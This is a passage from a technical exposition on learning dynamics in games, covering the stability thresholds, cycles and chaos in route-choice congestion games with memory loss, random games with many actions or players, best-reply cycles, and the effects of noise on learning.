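Drivers choosing between two roads are playing a potential game, and in potential games the continuous-time learning equations always settle. If the drivers learn in discrete steps, they can crowd onto one road, switch together to the other, and never settle. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens and how forgetting affects it in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*.

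### The model

A large population makes the same trip every day, and a share x of it takes route 1. Each driver is too small to affect the traffic. The cost of a route, such as travel time, is proportional to its traffic. If D is the total traffic, route 1 costs (1 − b)Dx and route 2 costs bD(1 − x), where b is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the routes differ.

The two costs are equal at x = b, so b is the share of drivers on route 1 in the Nash equilibrium. When b = 0.4, route 1 clogs more easily than route 2 and carries 40% of the traffic. In this game the Nash split also minimises the total cost to all drivers.

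All drivers follow the Galla-Farmer rule with the same α, β and starting probabilities. A driver's payoff is minus the cost, and the cost of route 1 exceeds that of route 2 by D(x − b). One round therefore changes the log-odds of route 1 to

ln[x(t + 1)/(1 − x(t + 1))] = (1 − α) ln[x(t)/(1 − x(t))] − a[x(t) − b],

where a = βD is the population intensity of choice. (Bielawski and colleagues write σ for the memory loss α.) Traffic and sensitivity enter only through their product, so twice as many drivers have the same effect as drivers who are twice as sensitive.

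Suppose two identical roads each take 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses them. The fixed 10 minutes cancel out when drivers compare the roads, and D is 40 minutes. If β = 0.2 per minute, each minute a road saves raises a driver's odds of choosing it by 22%, and a = 8.

### The stability threshold

Suppose the two roads are identical (b = 1/2), drivers forget nothing, and 60% of them start on route 1. At a = 4, the share on route 1 falls to 50.1% the next day, and the drivers have practically settled. At a = 12, drivers overcorrect because they all react to the same jam. The share on route 1 goes from 60% to 31%, 81%, 9% and 93%, and then alternates between 7% and 93%.

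To find where this begins, set x(t + 1) = x(t) = x. The rest point satisfies

α ln[x/(1 − x)] = −a(x − b).

The equation has one solution that uses both routes. Without forgetting (α = 0), this solution is the Nash split b. With forgetting, it lies between b and 1/2 and approaches b as a grows.

Now move the log-odds a small distance d away from the rest point. This changes x by about x(1 − x)d, so after one round the distance is

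[1 − α − a x(1 − x)] d.

The distance shrinks if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, so the only condition is

a x(1 − x) < 2 − α.

In continuous time the corresponding rate is −α − a x(1 − x), which is always negative, so only large steps can cause instability. Bielawski and colleagues also prove that if the rest point attracts nearby starting points, it attracts every starting point with some drivers on each road.

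For b = 1/2 the rest point is x = 1/2 and the condition becomes a < 8 − 4α. The threshold for a is 8 for drivers who forget nothing and 4 for drivers who remember only the last day. For other values of b, finding the threshold requires solving the two equations together.

| Memory loss α | b = 0.5 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 7.22 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.14 | 10.4 |
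| 1 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.89 |

Forgetting lowers the threshold because it pulls the log-odds in the same direction as the payoffs do, which adds to the overshoot. It also moves the rest point towards an even split, where a given change in scores shifts more drivers. This second effect is large when the roads are very different. Without forgetting, the rest point can be stable at any a if the roads differ enough. At α = 0.5, no pair of roads gives a stable rest point once a exceeds about 37.

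Longer memory helps stabilise route choice, both for drivers who accumulate payoffs and for those who average them, whereas in Matching Pennies it destabilised players who accumulate payoffs. For drivers who average payoffs, β̃ = αβ replaces β, and with identical roads the stability condition is βD < 8/α − 4. The limit on βD is therefore 12 at α = 0.5 and 76 at α = 0.1.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that, in two-player games, larger steps can destabilise a rest point only when one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. Two drivers who want to avoid each other can specialise, one on each road, and the even mixture gives way to this arrangement before overshooting matters. Drivers in the population model cannot specialise because they all use the same mixed strategy. The alternation resembles the one that Pangallo and colleagues set aside as an artefact, because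 a single mistake by either of two players would end it. That objection does not apply to a large population, where individual mistakes average out.

### Cycles and chaos beyond the threshold

Bielawski and colleagues prove that when a is large enough, the long-run behavior depends on b. If b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), all paths except those from a countable set of starting points end in a two-step cycle. If b lies outside that interval, the dynamics are chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke.

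The interval arises because nearly everyone takes the route with the better score when a is very large. Let b = 0.4 and measure route 2's lead in score in units of D. Each day, the old lead first shrinks by the fraction α. It then rises by 0.6 if everyone took route 1, or falls by 0.4 if everyone took route 2.

At α = 0.5 the drivers can alternate forever. If route 2's lead is −0.13, everyone takes route 1 and the lead becomes 0.53. Everyone then takes route 2, and the lead returns to −0.13. At α = 0.25 they can't keep alternating, because the lead after each day on route 2 would approach 0.11, which is still positive, and at some point they would take route 2 two days running. For b below 1/2, alternation works when α is above (1 − 2b)/(1 − b), which is 1/3 for b = 0.4 and 0.89 for b = 0.1. With enough forgetting, drivers can therefore use both routes equally often even though the roads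 differ.

| Memory loss α | Rest point loses stability at (b = 0.4) | Interval for a two-step cycle | Large a, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 8.33 | only b = 0.5 | chaotic |
| 0.25 | a = 7.22 | 0.429 to 0.571 | chaotic |
| 0.5 | a = 6.14 | 0.333 to 0.667 | two-step cycle |
| 1 | a = 4.04 | 0 to 1 | two-step cycle |

Forgetting therefore makes the equilibrium unstable at lower traffic, but it also replaces chaos with a cycle that is easy to forecast. Simulations at b = 0.4 agree with the table. At α = 0 the cycle doubles in length as a grows, from two steps to four and so on, until play is chaotic. At α = 0.25 chaos begins at a much larger a, and at α = 0.5 nothing beyond the two-step cycle appears.

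The theorems don't establish how large a must be in a given game, and the pattern is less clear just beyond the threshold. Numerical maps of the parameters show that four-step cycles may occur even inside the interval.

### What Li-Yorke chaos means for a forecast

In Li-Yorke chaos, the paths from any two points in some uncountable set repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Two towns that start with slightly different traffic may have almost identical traffic one day and very different traffic some days later.

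The proof depends on finding a cycle of length three. In a system described by one number, such as x, such a cycle implies cycles of every other length and Li-Yorke chaos. It also implies that the number of paths an observer with limited precision can tell apart eventually grows by a factor of at least 1.6 per round.

The definition requires only that such starting points exist, and they can be so rare that nobody would ever start from one. *Interval maps mimicking circle rotations* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2024) studies the case without forgetting and proves that if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, a cycle of n steps attracts almost every starting point. For b = 0.4, or 2/5, the system is formally chaotic, but the drivers almost always end up in a predictable five-day cycle in which route 1 is crowded on two days.

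The same can happen with forgetting. At b = 0.4 and α = 0.25, calculating the scores by hand in the limit of very large a gives a seven-day cycle, with three days on route 1 and four on route 2.

Typical paths can also be irregular. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical evidence of this near a = 31.05 and b = 0.375, again without forgetting. At these values, one cannot predict how crowded route 1 will be on a distant day, but one can predict how often it will be crowded in the long run. Those frequencies are the same for almost all starting points and determine the long-run average travel cost.

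At other parameter values, the long-run pattern depends on the starting point. For example, at a = 26 and b = 0.3868, some starting points lead to a four-step cycle and others to a six-step cycle.

### Average traffic and average cost

Without forgetting, the average share on route 1 always converges to the Nash split b, however irregular the daily traffic. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) state this in *The route to chaos in routing games* for every a and every starting point with some drivers on both roads. Each day changes the log-odds by −a(x − b), so the total change over T days is −a times the sum of the daily differences x − b. The log-odds stay within fixed bounds because a road with a big lead soon loses it. The sum of the differences is therefore bounded, so their average goes to zero as T grows.

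The average cost does not converge to its equilibrium value, because crowding a road costs more than emptying it saves. Chotibut and colleagues show that the cost, relative to the optimum, is 1 plus the variance of x divided by b(1 − b). For identical roads and no forgetting, the two-step cycle gives these values:

| Population intensity of choice a | Share on route 1, alternating | Average cost relative to the optimum |
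|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 78% and 22% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 86% and 14% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 93% and 7% | 1.74 |
| 20 | 99% and 1% | 1.97 |

As a grows, the cost approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value for this game. A driver who took route 1 every day would have an average cost equal to the optimum. Average traffic is exactly at equilibrium in every row, so measuring it alone would not reveal the excess cost.

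With forgetting, the average share on route 1 need not equal the Nash equilibrium b. The same summation now gives an average share of b minus α/a times the average log-odds. At b = 0.4, α = 0.5 and a = 20, the share alternates between 96% and almost zero. It averages 48%, compared with 40% at the Nash equilibrium and 41% at the rest point. Forgetting has made traffic predictable, but the cost is again nearly twice the optimum. In some chaotic cases with forgetting, averages never converge from certain starting points. Bielawski and colleagues construct paths that stay near the rest point, then near a two-step cycle, then near the rest point again, each time for longer.

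### How far the result depends on identical drivers

The overshoot requires that everyone reacts to the same news at the same time. If a random fraction f of the drivers updates each day and the rest keep their old scores, the condition for small disturbances becomes

f[α + a x(1 − x)] < 2.

With identical roads, no forgetting and f = 0.1, the threshold rises from 8 to 80. Whether to expect cycles on a real road therefore depends partly on how many drivers reconsider their route on a typical day.

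Habits can also stabilise traffic, but only if they last. Suppose half the drivers start by taking route 1 on 99% of days and the other half on 1%. Few drivers are near indifference, so a small difference in travel cost moves little traffic. Without forgetting, the even split withstands small disturbances for a up to 202. With forgetting, the difference between any two drivers' log-odds shrinks by the fraction α each day, so the population becomes uniform and the original threshold applies again.

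Chaos can still arise among many learners who differ from one another, as Bielawski and colleagues prove in their 2025 work on heterogeneous populations. For drivers without memory loss, Chotibut and colleagues also extend their results to more than two roads, to a finite number of drivers, and to costs that rise faster than traffic. Steeper costs make the effect of traffic stronger. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers two identical roads whose cost rises with the p-th power of traffic, and notes that drivers' learning rate must be inversely proportional to that cost to keep the parameter a unchanged. With a fixed learning rate and p = 4, doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16.

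In 2023, Bielawski and colleagues left open how forgetting affects behaviour when there are more than two roads. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), which reviews several variants of the rule, reports that complex behaviour persists in most of them and that memory loss can prevent chaos under certain conditions. The choice of learning rule also matters. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three stepwise models in a congestion game, and one of them converged at any step size.

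EWA drivers also never look for patterns. In the two-step cycle with a = 20, anyone who noticed the alternation could take an almost empty road every day. If enough drivers did this, the cycle would break down. Long, regular cycles are therefore less plausible among people than among simple algorithms that update on a fixed schedule.

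## Games with many actions or many players

In the route-choice game, one number described the state of play. With two players and 50 actions each, the state takes 98 numbers and the game has 5,000 payoffs. Two-action games fall into four classes, but games this large have no similarly manageable classification, and simulating one reveals little about the others. Galla and Farmer therefore drew the payoffs at random, held them fixed while two players learned, and repeated this for many games. Their results describe what typically happens for given values of a few payoff statistics.

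### Drawing the games

Each payoff comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Payoffs for different pairs of actions are independent, but the two players' payoffs for the same pair have correlation Γ (gamma). At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

The scale of β needs care. If the opponent mixes evenly over M actions, the expected payoff of an action is the average of M random numbers, and its standard deviation is only σ/√M. Payoff differences therefore shrink as the game grows, and at a fixed β the players in a very large game would choose almost at random. Galla and Farmer let β grow with √M to compensate. The quantity on the horizontal axis of their stability diagram is

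μ = (α/β) × √M/σ,

which compares forgetting with the payoff differences that players face when they mix evenly. They write it simply as α/β, because their units absorb √M and σ. Their simulations used a scaled β of 0.01, which for 50 actions and σ = 1 means an ordinary β of about 0.07.

### What the simulations gave

The 2011 preprint covers correlations Γ from −1 to 0, which Galla and Farmer thought more realistic than positive ones. In the version published in 2013, they distinguish three regimes: a single stable rest point, a huge number of stable rest points, and chaos.

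| | Large μ (fast forgetting) | Small μ (slow forgetting) |
|---|---|---|
| Γ below 0 | one rest point | mostly chaos, some limit cycles |
| Γ above 0 | one rest point | very many stable rest points |

The lower right cell fits what we know about potential games, because at Γ = 1 the players share every payoff.

To measure how complicated the chaotic motion was, Galla and Farmer computed the dimension of the attractor, the set on which play ends up. A rest point has dimension 0 and a limit cycle has dimension 1. For chaos they used a formula based on the Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of the strategy space. The formula adds the exponents from largest to smallest for as long as the sum stays at or above zero. The dimension is the number of exponents added, plus their sum divided by the absolute value of the next exponent. For example, exponents of 0.05, 0 and −0.2 give 2 + 0.05/0.2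 = 2.25.

In games with 50 actions, the attractors ranged from limit cycles to very high-dimensional chaos. The dimension was highest when players had long memories and Γ was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. The dimension also tended to rise with the number of actions, though they could not tell whether it has a limit.

These estimates are less reliable where the dimension is highest. Galla and Farmer discarded the first 150,000 rounds of each run, then continued until the estimate varied by less than 5%, for up to a million rounds. They dropped the runs that never reached this standard, and at very high dimension only a small fraction reached it.

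In the chaotic regime, the players' total payoff changed in bursts separated by quiet periods. Galla and Farmer compare this to the clustered volatility of financial markets and suggest that such clustering may be a generic property of complicated games. The resemblance is weak evidence about markets, since very different processes can produce bursts.

### Computing the stability boundary

Galla and Farmer also calculated where the single rest point loses stability, using methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets. The calculation assumes infinitely many actions and continuous time.

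The first step is to average over all possible payoff tables. In a large game, an action's expected payoff is a sum of many small random terms, so its statistics can be computed without knowing the table. The 2M probabilities then reduce to one representative action. Let x be its probability multiplied by M, so that x = 1 means the player chooses it as often as under even mixing. With time suitably rescaled, it follows

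d(ln x)/dt = η + Γ × feedback − μ ln x − ρ.

The noise η stands for the payoff the action earns against the opponent's changing strategy. The feedback term arises because the opponent reacts to how often the player has used the action, and this reaction changes the action's payoff. In a competitive game Γ is negative, so using an action more lowers its payoff. The third term represents forgetting, and ρ keeps the average of x at 1.

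The noise must be consistent with the behaviour it produces. Its variance equals q, the average of x² over the opponent's actions, because payoffs are more spread out against an opponent who concentrates on a few actions.

At a rest point the noise freezes into a constant that differs between actions. The case Γ = 0 can be solved by hand, because the feedback disappears and ln x = (η − ρ)/μ. The logarithm of x is then normally distributed with variance q/μ². Since x averages 1, its mean square is exp(q/μ²), which must again equal q:

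q = exp(q/μ²).

This equation has a solution only if μ is at least √e, or about 1.65.

The last step is to disturb the payoffs slightly. A small lasting change of size ε in an action's payoff changes x by xε/μ, so the mean square change in x is q/μ² times the mean square change in the payoffs. This changes the opponent's payoffs by the same mean square amount, and the opponent's reaction multiplies the mean square change by q/μ² again. The sum of these changes is finite only if q/μ² is below 1.

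| μ | Spread q | Factor per reaction, q/μ² | Total disturbance relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 | 1.99 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 1.65 (√e) | 2.72 | 1 | unlimited |

For negative Γ, feedback dampens each reaction, so the boundary lies at a smaller μ. The boundary reaches μ = 0 at Γ = −1, which agrees with the proof that players who forget always settle in two-player zero-sum games. For positive Γ, feedback reinforces each reaction, the rest-point equation can have several solutions, and the method fails.

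The calculation is in continuous time, so the boundary depends only on Γ and μ, and large steps cannot cause the instability. In two-player games with two actions, by contrast, continuous-time play always settles if the players forget.

Galla and Farmer checked the boundary by lowering α/β until more than half of ten random games failed to settle within 15,000 rounds. The results agreed closely with the theory. The calculation does not show what happens beyond the boundary, so the evidence for chaos there comes from simulation.

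### More players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extends the analysis to any number of players p. If each player has M actions, an action's expected payoff averages over M^(p−1) combinations of the other players' actions, so √(M^(p−1)) replaces √M in μ.

The same argument as before gives the boundary at Γ = 0. Each player now receives disturbances from p − 1 opponents, and the rest point is stable only if

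μ > √(e(p − 1)).

With many players, the boundary of the unstable region is almost the same at every negative Γ, partly because p players cannot all be strong rivals of one another. If all payoffs sum to zero, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is −1/(p − 1), which is −0.5 for three players and −0.1 for eleven. Sanders and colleagues conclude that in competitive games the unstable region expands to fill the whole diagram as p grows.

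Even zero-sum games can become chaotic over a range of positive μ when they have three or more players, whereas with two players chaos requires perfect memory. This is consistent with the proof that learning converges in networks of zero-sum games, because that proof covers networks in which players meet in pairs. A general three-player zero-sum game can contain any two-player game, since one can add a third player whose actions don't affect anyone's payoff and who receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs.

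Large games are hard to simulate. With ten players and ten actions each, the payoff table has 100 billion entries. The largest games that Sanders and colleagues compared with theory had 50 actions for two players, 12 for three, 6 for four and 4 for five. Simulation and theory agreed well for two players but less well for five, where play settled at somewhat lower values of μ than the theory predicts. They attribute the gap to the small number of actions, and found that it narrowed as they added actions to two-player games.

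Their examples for three players with 20 actions, at a scaled β of 0.05, show how much can change within the unstable region:

| α | Γ | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | settles quickly |
| 0.038 | −0.5 | limit cycle |
| 0.037 | −0.5 | chaos of low dimension |
| 0.01 | −0.5 | chaos of high dimension, with an action's probability varying by a factor of up to 10²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | looks chaotic for a long time, then suddenly settles |

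Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if they had found no rest point or cycle after 500,000 rounds. A few of those runs might have settled later, and the same uncertainty applies to all such simulations.

The conclusion that more players bring more chaos also depends on how β is scaled. The table below gives the boundary at Γ = 0 in ordinary units, for ten actions per player and σ = 1.

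| Players | Boundary in μ | Boundary in α/β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.00016 |

If players keep the same α and β as others join the game, they move towards the stable side. Each action's payoff averages over so many combinations of the other players' actions that all actions look alike, so players settle into choosing almost evenly. Sanders and colleagues scale β up to exclude this case because players hardly learn anything in it. Which assumption is suitable depends on the players being modelled. Even with a fixed β, if the game has a strict pure Nash equilibrium and β/α is large, there can also be a stable rest point close to that equilibrium.

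### Many players with two actions each

When payoffs come from many separate interactions between pairs, as they often do, adding players has the opposite effect. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud proposed a model of this kind, the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game, named after a model of magnets with random interactions. Each round, every player chooses one of two actions and plays it against all the others in two-player games with random payoffs.

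Chan and Galla found the same three regimes here in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*. They measured each player's strategy by m, the probability of one action minus the probability of the other. If neither action has a built-in advantage, even mixing (m = 0 for everyone) is a rest point, and it is stable when

α/β > (1 + Γ)σ/2.

Here Γ is the correlation between the two players' incentives in each pair, and σ is the standard deviation of the total incentive a player would face if all opponents used pure strategies. The formula follows from two rates. Near m = 0, forgetting pulls each m back towards 0 at a rate proportional to 2α/β. By a standard result on large random matrices, the opponents' incentives push the fastest-growing combination of strategies away from 0 at a rate proportional to (1 + Γ)σ.

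At Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.25. In Chan and Galla's simulations of 100 players, play settled when α/β was 0.3 and kept fluctuating when it was 0.1. If the stakes of each pair's game stay fixed, σ grows with the square root of the number of opponents. Increasing the group from 101 players to 401 then doubles the threshold, so a group that had settled may start to fluctuate even if its members learn in the same way as before.

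Built-in preferences make learning more stable, because a player who does better on average with one action leans towards it and reacts less to the other players. Chan and Galla also let some players abstain when they expect to earn less than a fixed cost of taking part. Raising that cost makes play more stable, because these players take part less often. Adding more players who can abstain destabilises play at first, but under some conditions adding still more makes it stable again.

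### Best-reply cycles

The stability diagram describes an average over games. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer proposed a test for a single payoff table in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2019). The players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, until play either reaches a pure Nash equilibrium or, as in Matching Pennies, enters a loop called a best-reply cycle.

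The predicted rate of non-convergence is C/(C + n), where C is the number of each player's actions that belong to a cycle and n is the number of pure equilibria. For a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle that uses two actions per player, the predicted rate is 2/3.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each:

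- Bush-Mosteller reinforcement learning
- fictitious play
- the replicator dynamics
- EWA with δ = 1 and κ = 1, learning from expected payoffs
- the same EWA rule, learning from the opponent's actual moves
- a version in which each player anticipates the opponent's next EWA update

For every rule, the predictor explained more than 75% of the variation in non-convergence across groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria (a weighted R² above 0.75). It applies to such groups and cannot give the exact chance that a single game converges. The rules fairly often differed in which games converged. The predictor overestimated non-convergence for reinforcement learning and fictitious play, and fictitious play often converged to mixed equilibria, which taking turns can never reach.

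Near-ties between payoffs also cause errors. If a player's best reply has a payoff of 16 and another action has a payoff of 15, a learner may choose the second action and leave the cycle. When Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer replaced every best reply's payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the correlation became nearly perfect for all the rules except fictitious play.

Without running any learning rule, one can count how common cycles are. With two actions each and unrelated payoffs, there are 16 possible arrangements of best replies and 2 of them form a cycle. This is the one eighth of games that the earlier taxonomy calls cyclic. With 30 actions each:

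| Best replies in the game | Share of games |
|---|---|
| pure equilibria only | 16% |
| cycles and pure equilibria | 48% |
| cycles only | 36% |

Competition makes cycles even more common. With 10 actions and Γ = −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) proved a related result for games with more players in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*. Among random games with a given number of pure equilibria, the share in which best replies always lead to a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

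The 2019 study simulated EWA with α = 0.18, β = √M and σ = 1. These values give μ = 0.18, well inside the unstable region unless the game is close to zero-sum. But with 20 actions, β is about 4.5, so a payoff advantage of 1 moves the log-odds by 4.5 in a single round. The scaled β is 1, a hundred times the value Galla and Farmer used. Some of the non-convergence may therefore come from large steps, and the study is weaker evidence than Galla and Farmer's about players who adjust gradually.

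### What the players' preferences determine

Best replies show only which action each player likes most. The preference graph includes more information. It has a point for every pure outcome of the game and an arrow wherever one player would gain, or at least not lose, by switching alone, though it doesn't show how much the player gains. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) studied how far this graph determines where learning goes under a family of continuous-time rules without forgetting, which includes the replicator dynamics.

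They prove that if a set of strategies is stable and attracts nearby play, then no arrow leads out of the pure outcomes it contains. In Matching Pennies the arrows run in a loop through all four outcomes, so no region smaller than the whole square can attract play. This agrees with the endless circling we found for players with perfect memory.

The converse holds for subgames, in which each player is restricted to some of their actions. If no arrow leads out of a subgame, play that starts close to it approaches it. The converse can fail for other sets of outcomes. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two actions each in which no arrow leaves a certain set, yet play that starts arbitrarily close to the set drifts away. They also give a condition on the sizes of the payoffs that guarantees stability for any set of outcomes. It applies, for example, to a three-player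 version of Matching Pennies in which play approaches a loop through six of the eight outcomes.

A modeller can therefore use the preference graph to rule out candidates for long-run play, but usually needs the payoffs to confirm one. This also matters to designers of learning agents, since two sets of numerical rewards that rank outcomes the same way can lead to different long-run play. The theory does not cover forgetting. A little forgetting should shift a stable set only slightly, while a lot can replace the set with a single mixed rest point.

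### Are some games unlearnable?

Galla and Farmer conjectured in 2011 that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. They reason that if play follows a low-dimensional attractor, a careful opponent can predict what comes next from similar moments in the past, but that in high dimensions this would take an impossible amount of data. Finding past moments that match the present to within a tenth in every direction takes roughly 100 observations on a two-dimensional attractor and 10²⁰ on a twenty-dimensional one. The published version claims only that behaviour is inherently unpredictable "at least for some learning algorithms".

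The narrower wording is better supported because searching the past is only one way to forecast. In the simulations with a scaled β of 0.01, strategies change little from one round to the next, so an opponent who can see the current strategy can predict the next one well. High dimension mainly prevents long-range forecasts.

Chaos depends on the players as well as the game. If the players forget fast enough, they settle in all of these games, but fast forgetting also makes them respond less to payoffs. With 50 actions and Γ = 0, the equations above imply that players exactly on the stability boundary earn on average one standard deviation more than they would by mixing evenly, where the standard deviation is that of the payoffs of the 50 actions. The best action typically earns 2.25 standard deviations more than even mixing, but the players choose it only about 12% of the time. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick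 game without built-in preferences, players who settle at even mixing have not learned to favor any action.

Players in chaos can do better by this measure. Averaging the Sato-Crutchfield equations over a long time gives a limit on regret, because forgetting keeps the log-probabilities within bounds and their average rate of change therefore goes to zero. No single action would have earned more than (α/β) ln M per round above what the player earned. With 50 actions, σ = 1 and μ = 0.2, this limit is 0.11, while the players who settled at the boundary fall short of their best action by about 0.29. Although the chaotic players never settle, they exploit their opponents' average behaviour more fully.

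*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* gives a different kind of support for the 2011 conjecture. It proves that in some games no dynamics can lead to even approximate Nash equilibrium from every starting point. This is stronger than the result on uncoupled rules in the first section because it also covers dynamics in which players use one another's payoffs. It does not establish the conjecture, because dynamics can fail to reach equilibrium from some starting points without being chaotic, and the theorem does not show that typical large games are of this kind.

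*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review that covers the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game, concludes that complex situations are generically unlearnable and that people must accept satisfactory rather than optimal outcomes. This is a reasonable reading of models in which everyone uses this family of rules, but it leaves open how much players would gain by communicating or using a different rule.

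### Is real play near the chaotic region?

Galla and Farmer suggest that it may be, based on the pooled estimate of α/β ≈ 0.03. Placing that estimate on the diagram also requires the number of actions, the spread of the payoffs and κ. For two players with four actions each and σ = 1, μ is 0.06 if payoffs accumulate. If payoffs are averaged, μ is 0.6 with α = 0.1 and β = 3.3. Both values are far below the boundary of 1.65 at Γ = 0. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.25, μ is 2.4 with averaging, which is on the stable side. Near Γ = −1, almost any positive μ is stable.

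The estimate suggests that people's memories are often long enough to destabilise play in a large random game. It doesn't show that people in the experiments behaved chaotically, because those games had few actions and the boundary holds for infinitely many. Laboratory sessions are also short, and it takes many rounds to see whether players with long memories will settle.

It is also unclear whether large real games resemble random ones. Galla and Farmer argue that any game has a place on the diagram because any payoff table is a possible draw, but a possible draw can be very unusual. Suppose each player has 50 actions, each with a random payoff that does not depend on what the opponent does. The players' payoffs are uncorrelated, so Γ = 0, where the diagram shows chaos at μ = 0.2, yet each player settles on a logit response to fixed payoffs. Real payoffs also tend to have structure that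 independent draws lack. A shop earns nearly the same whether it charges 10.00 or 10.01, and price competition is often supermodular, which helps learning to settle.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer treat the random game as a baseline and compare it with the ecologist Robert May's work on random food webs. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which led ecologists to ask what makes real ones last. If real games with many actions do settle, something in their payoffs should likewise explain it. For a given game, a modeller can check the payoff table directly to see whether the game belongs to a class with a convergence proof and whether its best replies form cycles. When the table is unknown, the diagram gives a starting estimate.

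## Checking the prediction against noisy and observed play

Most of the stability results so far assume that players respond to each other's choice probabilities, but real players have to learn from the one action they see each round. The difference matters most in cyclic games, where noise can make a stable rest point look like a cycle.

### Shrinking the batch

Simulations can connect deterministic and noisy learning by varying the batch size n, the number of rounds played between updates. An infinite batch gives the deterministic map, and a batch of one gives ordinary play. In between, players update on the average of n payoffs, and the random error in that average is proportional to 1/√n. A modeller can check a deterministic result by reducing n step by step and seeing whether the result still holds at n = 1.

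Pangallo and colleagues checked the prediction against noisy play in two-action games in their 2017 preprint. If α is small relative to β, play in dominance-solvable games is irregular at first and then steadies near the pure equilibrium, because players who almost always choose the same action rarely surprise each other. In coordination games, a lucky run in the opening rounds can take a pair to the better equilibrium, but chance has little effect once they have settled near either one.

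The simulations of cyclic games used the lopsided game from the section on two-action games, with α = 0.2. At β = 1, where the deterministic map is chaotic, the probabilities at n = 1 still swing from edge to edge, much as they do in the map. At β = 0.1, where the map settles, they fluctuate widely around the rest point. Noise also smooths out the pattern in which narrow ranges of chaos alternate with limit cycles as α changes. Deterministic results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether play cycles, but not to whether a particular α gives chaos or a limit cycle.

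This method suits players with δ = 1. If a player takes both actions during a longer batch, it is unclear which payoffs count as forgone. At n = 1, a lower δ makes play noisier, because the attractions also depend on which action the player happened to take.

### Oscillations around a stable point

*Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) showed that noise can keep players circling a point that is stable in the deterministic equations. Galla simulated rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, where the even mixture is stable if α is above 0.0017. At α = 0.01 the deterministic map spirals into the even mixture, but players who updated after every ten rounds kept circling it.

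This happens because the eigenvalues at these settings are 0.99 ± 0.058i, so a disturbance rotates as it shrinks. Each full rotation takes about 108 updates, after which 41% of the disturbance remains. Each batch of moves adds another disturbance before the earlier ones have died away.

In Matching Pennies with κ = 1 we can estimate the size of these oscillations. Let u and v again be half the log-odds of Heads for Row and Column. Each update removes a share 2α − α² of the average u². If Heads counts as +1 and Tails as −1, the payoffs add β² times the square of Column's average move, which is about v² + (1 − v²)/n near the centre. The two players' variances are equal by symmetry, so gain and loss balance when

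Var(u) = β² / (n[2α − α² − β²(1 − 1/n)]).

The table shows the range within one standard deviation of the centre, for β = 0.1. The rest point is stable in both columns.

| Batch size n | Chance of Heads, α = 0.2 | Chance of Heads, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For large batches, the variance multiplied by n grows sharply as β approaches the stability threshold. At n = 1, the formula reduces to β²/(2α − α²), which increases smoothly through the threshold, so the size of the swings in ordinary play does not show which side of the threshold a pair is on.

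A better way to tell noise-driven oscillations from true cycles is to enlarge the batch. As the batch size n grows, noise-driven oscillations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, whereas a true cycle keeps its size.

The shape of the path also helps to show whether the deterministic rule is stable. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, simulated Matching Pennies with a different rule, in which players adjust towards higher payoffs while a slow average of their own past strategies pulls them back. When the deterministic rule was stable, the noisy path filled a cloud around the centre, and its power spectrum, which measures how much of the movement occurs at each frequency, had a single peak. When the rule was unstable, the path stayed mostly near the edges and the spectrum had several sharp peaks, like that of a noisy square wave. Close to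 the threshold the two cases looked alike, because noise pushed the path out to the edges even when the rule was stable.

If the rest point is stable, deterministic players earn zero on average. Sanders and colleagues also found that when noisy players learned at different speeds, one of them could earn a positive average payoff.

Averaging over many pairs can hide fluctuations and cycles in individual pairs. Galla found that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the average of 1,000 noisy runs reproduced the deterministic path, although single runs fluctuated. In a cyclic game, pairs drift out of step with one another, so their average can look settled while every pair is cycling.

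### Autocorrelation in a player's moves
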